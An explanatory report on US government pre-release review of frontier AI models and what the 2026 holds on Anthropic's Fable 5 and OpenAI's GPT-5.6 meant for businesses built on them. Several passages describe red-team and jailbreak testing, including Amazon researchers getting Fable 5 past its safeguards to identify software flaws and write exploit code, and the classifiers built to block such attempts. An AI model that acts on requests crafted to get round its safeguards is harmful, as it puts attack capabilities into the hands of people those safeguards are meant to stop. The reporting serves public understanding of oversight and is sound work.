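# Government review of frontier AI models before release: what it means for businesses that depend on them

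## What a pre-release review is and who waits for it

A pre-release review is an examination of a finished AI model by a government, or by testers it appoints, before the model is generally available. US officials have tested models this way since 2024, by agreement with the companies that make them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a formal but voluntary procedure. Within the month the government had twice kept finished models from ordinary customers, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

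The reviews concern frontier models, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines as general-purpose models that equal or surpass the most advanced ones of the day. A model can therefore lose that status within months. The companies that train frontier models are called developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, while Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build advanced models.

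Most businesses that depend on a frontier model had no part in training it. These downstream users run a developer's model internally or build products on it. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, gives customer-service platforms, fraud detection and clinical decision support as examples. A review is between the government and the developer, but downstream users also wait for the result.

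### From the end of training to a working product

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, illustrates the steps before a release. After training, the developer's own staff test what the model can do and how easily someone could misuse it, and they build safeguards to match. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers on this work in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI takes similar steps. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, covers, in order, training, internal use by staff, tests of biological, hacking and self-improvement abilities, and safeguards.

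Outside testers usually arrive while the developer is still changing things. The biosecurity group SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, gave dates for its work on OpenAI's latest flagship. It got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and filed its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first touched it. The testers had found that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. So a test can change the product, and someone then has to test the changed product, which is one reason nobody can schedule this stage to the day. (SecureBio is not a government body, and its dates are no guide to how long official testers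 took.)

Government testers work during the same period. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, does most of this testing. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

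This is the first point where a government can cause a wait, because a developer that has promised officials access has to leave them time to use it. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review window of up to 30 days for any "covered frontier model", its term for a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

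Trusted partners, organisations that may use a model before its general release, get access after the window. When Anthropic introduced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Developers also give some ordinary customers early access to get their assessment. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe had tried the model on a codebase of 50 million lines, and that the trading firm IMC had used its own trading-analysis tests to evaluate it. Under the order, officials help choose partners for covered models. They can also ask a developer to limit access to partners for a time, and the order sets no maximum period. Hayes and colleagues therefore warn that general release can be delayed by more than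 30 days.

General release is when any paying customer can use the model. A business may reach it through the developer's own apps or through an API, the interface by which one company's software sends requests to another's. Many large companies instead use a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Some models on these platforms are open only to approved organisations, such as the one announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Some versions stay restricted permanently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells its current top model to all users as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards, while organisations in security or biomedical research must apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

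A hold is time during which customers cannot use a finished model because of a government review, request or order. It can begin after release, as it did for Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off three days after launch to comply with a government directive. Companies also delay or limit releases on their own initiative. Anthropic chose not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It offered Fable 5 in full through its API on the first day, but planned to include it in subscription plans for only two weeks and then charge separately, because it could not predict demand.

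Finally, the downstream user has to check whether its instructions still work on the new model, whether answers have got better or worse for its own customers, and how the change affects its costs and contracts. There was more to check than usual with Fable 5. Anthropic said the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, so a product built on Fable 5 would occasionally get its answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of all traffic, including through cloud platforms, which would matter to any company that had promised its own clients stricter terms. Government officials have no role in these checks, but a company without early access can't start them until general release, so a four-week hold delays its launch by about four weeks unless its schedule has slack elsewhere.

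### Notifying, testing, delaying, approving

News reports and company statements use "review", "vetting" and "testing" almost interchangeably for several different arrangements. Which arrangement is in force matters a great deal to someone waiting for a model.

Notification only requires the developer to tell the government something. President Biden's 2023 order on AI worked roughly this way. Developers had to report when they trained a model above a certain size (DeepLearning.AI, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*) and share safety test results (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). A developer could file its report and still release the model on the day it had planned.

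A testing arrangement gives officials access to the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first such US agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) that they were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. Testers could report a problem and suggest a fix, but the developer still decided when to release.

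Government testing does not amount to clearance. Anthropic said that the US government was among those who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and its sister model before launch, according to Quartz, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of dangerous requests. A directive still took both models offline. For a business that depends on a model, "tested by the US government" in a launch announcement does not guarantee that the model will stay available.

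Delay means the developer holds back a finished model for a time, because it agreed to or because officials asked. The 30-day window is one example. Another came before the order, in spring 2026, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

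Under an approval system, a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it. China is the usual example. Loesel, a critic of pre-release vetting, describes how Beijing began in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 added security assessments and registration for public generative AI services. Regulators then began withholding registration until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. On paper, the United States has no such system. The June order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and an analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

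The difference between delay and approval is smaller in practice. If a developer believes that refusing a request will lead to something worse, it will wait until officials are satisfied, whatever the document calls the process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded by 26 June that the voluntary programme was really a preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress, on the other side of US politics, largely agreed.

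### Why Washington moved from hands-off to review

The Trump administration did not originally plan any of this. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump rescinded the Biden order, and a few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Voluntary testing continued, however. The institute that had signed the 2024 agreements became CAISI, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

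The turning point came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic was describing its own product, but those two claims were not hard to check, since the maintainers of both programs had already patched the flaws.

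Officials concluded that a model that finds security holes for defenders will also find them for criminals and hostile states, and faster than most organisations can install fixes. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive had in effect told Washington he had built "a cyber weapon". Holding back one company's model could not remove the risk, because by early May, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities and Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up.

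On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated versions of its older agreements. Two days later Loesel, an opponent of government vetting, wrote that the administration should keep CAISI's voluntary tests but go no further, because he expected any checkpoint to expand once it existed. The order followed on 2 June. In August officials completed the voluntary framework, which sets out the detailed procedure for submitting models, but did not publish it.

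### A company with a launch date and no model

Suppose a firm sells software that answers customers' questions for online retailers. The product runs on a frontier model released a year ago. The model's developer has announced a successor, and early descriptions suggest it will handle refunds and disputed charges that now go to human staff. The firm has told its clients to expect the new version in spring. Its engineers think they need six weeks with the model before they can trust it with customers' money.

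The firm doesn't know whether the model will go through a review. The order's threshold is classified, but it is based on hacking ability. The firm has no interest in hacking, but a model that is good at customer service may well be good at hacking too. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unresolved points.

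If there is a review, the firm can't say how long it will last. The 30-day maximum applies to one stage, the partner stage has no maximum, and the developer could have to do more work on its safeguards after a bad test result. In the meantime, the retailers' customers can keep using the old model, though it won't handle the refunds. The old model is then a fallback model, meaning one the firm has already tested and can rely on if the model it prefers is late or withdrawn.

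The firm also doesn't know who will get the model first. Hayes and colleagues point out that a delay for everyone changes little between competitors. They worry about a rival that gets early access as a trusted partner, and the order contains no criteria for choosing these partners. Such a rival could finish its six weeks of testing before this firm has made its first request to the new model.

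## What the current US review requires, and how binding it is

The June order, Executive Order 14409, established the review. Most of its three pages in the Federal Register cover other matters, such as defending government networks and hiring security specialists. Section 3 covers the review of AI models. It assigns duties to federal agencies but only makes an offer to developers.

### What the order provides

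Section 3(a) of the White House order directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles the government's electronic spying, decides which models have crossed that threshold. The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director in the White House and the head of CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it notable that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Unlike civilian regulators, intelligence agencies usually don't publish their criteria or give reasons for their decisions, so a business waiting for a model can expect little explanation.

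Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, give officials access to it if it does, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it early. The section requires none of these steps and has no penalty for a developer that skips them all.

The Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA share responsibility for designing the framework. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, therefore doesn't run the procedure. It tests models under its own agreements with developers, which are separate from the order. When CAISI announced the latest agreements in May, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported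 that officials were not blocking releases under them, though their reviews could influence how and when models came out.

Officials' access is "subject to appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Developers have good reason to want these terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that federal systems holding the answers could become a target for hackers. The order leaves open whether a developer may tell customers that a model is under review, so customers can't take a developer's silence as evidence that there is no review.

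The order sets no pass mark, doesn't require officials to issue a written decision or report by a set date, and gives developers no way to appeal. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, keeps the order from creating legally enforceable rights for anyone. If officials kept a model for 45 days instead of the 30 the order allows, neither the developer nor its customers could sue to enforce the limit.

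### Where the 30 days end

Under the White House order, the window ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". The partner phase comes next and has no maximum length. News stories usually describe the window as 30 days before release, which many readers will mistake for general release.

Suppose a developer plans to give its trusted partners a covered model on 1 March 2027. Officials could have access from 30 January, 30 days earlier. If the partners then have exclusive access for six weeks, ordinary customers get the model on 12 April, 72 days after the review began. A business that assumed it would get the model 30 days after the start of the review would have expected it on 1 March.

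The 30-day window is a maximum period of access, and nothing in the order requires the developer to stop working during it, so the review may add less than 30 days to a schedule. A developer that would have spent those weeks on its own tests might lose no time. How much the review delays a release depends on how finished the model must be when officials receive it, and on what the developer may do with it in the meantime. The order doesn't specify either, and officials left those details to the framework.

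### How 90 days became 30

On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described an earlier draft of the order, under which developers would share models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony because, The Next Web reported, he worried that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June cut the window to 30 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported.

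Accounts differ on whether the draft order's 90-day review would have been compulsory. The Next Web called it mandatory, while Axios called the draft framework voluntary. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also describes voluntary access for up to 90 days, with strong language in the draft on that point, and it deserves more weight because Gizmodo had a copy. An editors' note in Lawfare's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) adds that the signed text is nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May. The industry therefore seems to have won a shorter review window, not relief from a legal obligation, since the draft apparently never contained one.

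The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. In Axios's account of the draft, the 90 days ended at public release, while the signed order's 30 days end when partners get the model. If both descriptions are exact, a 30-day window followed by a 60-day partner phase would still give officials the model 90 days before the public. But Axios may have shortened the draft's wording, as reporters later did with the signed order.

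### The framework that outsiders can't read

The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with a larger group at the White House, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, though one of her sources said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

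Officials share the details only with companies that take part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, cites sources briefed on the meetings, who said the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, and excludes open models, which anyone can download. The sources said the framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art abilities or national security risks. The second term might cover more than the order, which mentions only hacking ability, but nobody outside the process can check.

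Two of the leaked terms affect timing. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early versions. The review would therefore come at the end of development, when the developer has less other work to do in the meantime. Axios also reported that during the 30 days the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan read this as a restriction on the developer's staff. If she is right, the developer could do little testing or repair during the 30 days and would spend most of them waiting. But the phrase is ambiguous, and if it refers to government employees, the restriction would have little effect on the schedule.

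The order requires officials to keep the hacking benchmark classified, but doesn't require this for the framework. The official who spoke to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified, but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objecting that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued similarly that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it.

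Hiding the benchmark is reasonable, since hostile states could learn from a published test what the NSA looks for, and developers could use it to keep their scores just below the threshold. It's much harder to see why the calendar or the criteria for choosing partners need the same protection. Secrecy also creates a problem for companies that haven't been briefed. Before the 4 August meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that they could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, since they would have to decide without seeing the terms.

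### What the autumn added

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order on AI, and six companies joined him in signing an accord. The order has no effect on releases. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The accord has more substance. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should:

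- monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- hire an independent outside auditor to assess the same thing
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and make sure that problems get fixed.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud platforms many downstream users rely on, have not signed it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that the measures will one day become law. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Duball, in *White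 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, similarly concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation.

These commitments do not require a developer to wait for an auditor before releasing a model. An auditor, like the developer's own testers, could still find a fault that the developer decides to fix before launch.

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump’s AI task force starts work*, it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's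 science advisers, and one member, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. They did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body writes and enforces rules for its own members, as one does for American stockbrokers.

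The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House statement. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. All five commitments are voluntary, and none sets a date for the auditors to finish their work or concerns release dates.

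The August framework is therefore the only one of these later additions that directly affects when a customer gets a new model. The reporting system could affect models already on sale, since a report of a serious jailbreak would give officials a reason to contact the developer. The task force could change the review by February. A business planning a spring launch will learn more from the task force's decisions about the review than from the names of the auditors.

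### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

The administration's best evidence that the review is voluntary is section 3(c), which rules out mandatory licensing. The White House tells its critics that it doesn't approve releases.

The Center for American Progress and Conner, writing in Lawfare, argue that the arrangement is licensing in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be worse than what the Biden administration had. They rely more on how officials behave than on the text. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI complied. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote to his staff that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term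 model" for releases. The framework did not exist yet, so the request had no written procedure behind it.

A source at Anthropic gave Axios an account that is more awkward for the White House, saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and that the company had "received explicit approval to deploy". If that's accurate, officials approved at least one release in June, whatever the order provides. This is one side's account, from a company in the middle of a dispute.

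Developers may also sometimes cooperate because it suits them. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 voluntarily. The largest developers helped to shape the framework and may gain sales from it, which would give them a reason to take part even without threats. Nolan found smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would drift towards "government-approved" closed models.

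There is no well-known case of a developer refusing a review, so it is unclear what would happen if one did. The Congressional Research Service lists possible refusal among the gaps in the order's coverage. It also suggests that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's model might affect the industry's compliance. Developers that saw the government take a competitor's product off the market will probably not treat the next request as optional.

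The review is legally voluntary, but its legal status is a poor guide to what developers will do. It isn't quite a licensing system either, because a licence holder normally knows the conditions, receives a decision and can rely on it afterwards. By its own account, Anthropic had the approval but lost the model three days after launch. This makes the review harder for downstream users to plan around, in some ways, than a licensing system would be, because a completed review doesn't ensure that a model will stay available.

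### What officials can do if a developer says no

An executive order is an instruction from the president to his officials. It can't create a new duty for a private company unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. This is the basis of the argument in Just Security that compulsory review needs a statute. No existing law plainly requires government permission to release an AI model, and the June order doesn't cite one.

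Section 3(c) of the order limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Officials who want to stop a release can therefore use that existing authority instead of the order.

**Export controls** are the strongest of these tools. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and violating the rules can be a crime. At 1 pm on a Friday in June, officials phoned Anthropic and told it to roll back its new models, citing a national security threat. At about 5:30 pm, a White House letter put the models under sweeping export controls. A company source told Axios that Anthropic had asked what the threat was so it could fix the problem, and that the government stood by its demand without giving details.

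One theory of how export law can reach customers inside the United States relies on "deemed exports". Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If access to a model is such a release, the developer must block every foreign national who lacks a licence, including people employed by its American customers. Few developers could check the nationality of everyone using an API on short notice, so the quickest way to comply is to switch the model off for everybody.

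The theory has serious weaknesses. Someone who uses a model through an API receives answers, while the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the source code stay on the developer's machines. Commerce has long treated the sale of computing power over the internet as a service, not as an export of the software involved, and selling access to a model through an API looks much like that. A particular answer might contain controlled technical knowledge, but that would be a reason to restrict that answer and would hardly justify treating every conversation as an export. The rule also doesn't apply to American citizens and permanent residents, so it can't by itself justify cutting them off. They lose access only because the developer can't separate them from everyone else in time.

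The government can keep a model offline for weeks even if its legal argument is weak. The developer faces penalties from the first day, while a court challenge takes months. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge agencies. The developer can still bring constitutional claims. But if it needs the government's goodwill for its next model, it has little reason to spend a year in court over this one, particularly when talks might bring the model back within weeks.

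**Procurement** works more slowly. The government is a large customer and can make testing a condition of buying, which gives officials influence over developers that want federal contracts, though less over those that don't. A good deal of business is at stake, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

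**Informal requests** need no legal authority, because the developer can in theory refuse. By 2 June, ten days before the call to Anthropic, Lawfare had published "AI Governance by Phone Call", an analysis by Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein. A request may leave no record for a court to examine or a customer to read, and it has no expiry date unless the officials who made it set one.

### What each instrument binds

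| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom? | What can a downstream user read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Yes, but it puts no duty on developers | Federal agencies | The full text |
| CAISI testing agreements | The 2024 versions were not legally binding | CAISI and the developers that signed | NIST's announcements |
| Voluntary framework, August | Not by law, though companies at the White House meeting agreed to it | Developers that take part | Press accounts based on leaks |
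| Executive order on terminology, 29 September | Yes, with no effect on releases | Federal agencies | News reports of its contents |
| Accord of 29 September and deadlines of 3 December | No; Trump calls the accord "morally binding" | The six companies | The two-page accord and a White House statement |
| Super Intelligence Force | It had set no binding rules at its first meeting | Its own members, for now | Officials' statements and news reports |
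| Export-control letter | Yes, with penalties | The company that receives it | Whatever the company, officials or reporters disclose |
| Informal request | No | The developer that officials contact | Often nothing until the story leaks |

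## What happened to customers when models were held in June and July 2026

In June 2026 officials sent Anthropic an export-control letter that cut off customers' access to two models they already had. Officials also made an informal request to OpenAI that month, which kept its new models from almost everyone for 13 days.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Any customer could buy Fable 5. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for), twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public* (Constantin, 2026). AWS offered Fable 5 from launch and recommended it for professional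 work in finance, law, marketing, sales and engineering (AWS, 2026).

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was then 10:21 pm in London and Saturday morning in Seoul. The letter barred foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed, from both models wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in time, so it cut off everyone. Late that evening AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

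Anthropic told customers that it was shutting off both models but that its other models would keep working, and it apologized for the disruption. It said it believed the directive was a misunderstanding and was working to restore access as soon as possible, but it gave no date. Customers could still use Opus 4.8. Anthropic also described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The model had launched only three days earlier, so that figure probably counts everyone who had access, whether or not they had used it.

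The shutdown followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters he saw no risk that other public models didn't already pose, according to O'Brien. Customers could not have foreseen the shutdown, because the report was private and the model was already on sale.

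For the next two weeks customers had little information, and some of it was wrong. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, Asianet Newsable reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, and its executives talked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026), a daily brief from the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, at first reported that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks. The consultancy corrected this and noted that Anthropic's status page still showed no restoration on 22 June.

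On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a Bloomberg story that Fortune (2026) carried. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had made safer for the public, stayed unavailable. This order makes some sense because officials could look at a hundred or so organisations one by one, but could not do the same for Fable 5's customers.

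The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July for people who used Anthropic's own apps and API. The model had been offline for 19 days, including 12 full weekdays, and on sale for about three of its first 22 days. Businesses that bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry had to wait a little longer. On 30 June, Anthropic told them only that access would return as quickly as possible.

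The model that came back also behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help, and it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and those requests then went to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. A software company that had tested Fable 5's coding on 10 June couldn't rely on those results in July.

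Because of the shutdown, subscribers also lost the last ten days of the two weeks in which their plans were to include Fable 5. When the model returned, they could spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it through 7 July. After that they had to pay for it with usage credits.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's customers did not yet have GPT-5.6 when it was held, so they did not lose a model they were already using. The company had been showing the models to officials for about a month before the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period.

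Two days later, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and planned a general release "in the coming weeks". It repeated Altman's objection to such a process as a long-term arrangement, adding that it kept the best tools from the people and businesses that needed them. OpenAI said it was complying because this looked like the best route to a wide release within weeks.

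About 20 companies got access at first. OpenAI didn't name them or say what kinds of organisations they were. They could use the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while everyone else, including ChatGPT users, had to wait. The preview was partly a test of the safeguards, and OpenAI warned these companies that the filters might refuse some legitimate requests or pause an answer for a second check. It wanted their feedback to help it reduce these interruptions before the wider release. Companies that got access on 9 July may therefore have had fewer interruptions when they started than the preview companies did.

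The hold covered three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol was the flagship, and OpenAI called it its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. OpenAI described Terra, the mid-range model, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna was cheaper still. OpenAI reported strong gains on a hacking benchmark for all three, which may be why the preview restrictions also applied to the two cheaper models. The government's request did not cover GPT-5.5, so no existing products stopped working. For a business content with GPT-5.5, the hold mostly delayed a price cut.

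OpenAI made GPT 5.6 generally available on Thursday 9 July, having confirmed the date only a day or so ahead. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had cleared anything: "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. This is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told his staff two weeks before.

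Thirteen days passed between the preview and the general release, but the government's request may have delayed the release by more or less than that. OpenAI sometimes staggers launches on its own, and if it would have done so here, the request added less than thirteen days. But if the month of private demonstrations pushed back the announcement itself, the delay was longer and customers saw only the end of it.

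### How long each group waited

| Customer | Without the model from | Access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users who bought from Anthropic | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| Fable 5 users on AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | 12 June | No date given on 30 June | At least 19 |
| Approved US users of Mythos 5 | 12 June | From 26 June | About 14 |
| International partners using Mythos 5 | 12 June | Still waiting on 30 June | At least 18 |
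| About 20 approved users of GPT-5.6 | No wait after the announcement | 26 June | 0 |
| Everyone else who wanted GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

At first, customers lost access regardless of nationality. The Commerce letter was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic shut everyone out, so a bank in Ohio and a bank in Frankfurt lost Fable 5 on the same evening. If both bought directly from Anthropic, they also got it back on the same day.

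The gap between US and foreign customers opened on 26 June for the restricted versions. Mythos 5 returned to US organisations only, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. The GPT-5.6 preview was also limited to the United States, according to the headline of AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). A foreign company that wanted either model in the last days of June was therefore at a disadvantage that no preparation would have removed.

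SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, may have lost access before the general shutdown. Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark* reports that the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off the carrier because its parent group had past business ties to China. This account needs better confirmation because it comes from a software vendor's blog, which also calls Project Glasswing classified even though Anthropic had publicly announced the programme and named its main partners.

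The shutdown revived an argument in Europe about "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or region controls. On 16 June, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually move to home-grown models, though it conceded that Europe had no real alternative to the American ones. This was an early prediction, and the article had no figures on whether many foreign customers had actually moved.

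### What the holds cost

There is little published evidence of harm from the holds, and most of it concerns Anthropic, not its customers. Neither company's announcements name a customer that lost money or postponed a product, and neither does O'Brien's report for the Associated Press on both holds. Customers may have been harmed without saying so, since a business has little reason to publicize an outage and none to disclose that it postponed a feature it had never announced. Developers can see when a customer's traffic moves to another of their models, but they had no reason to publish that either.

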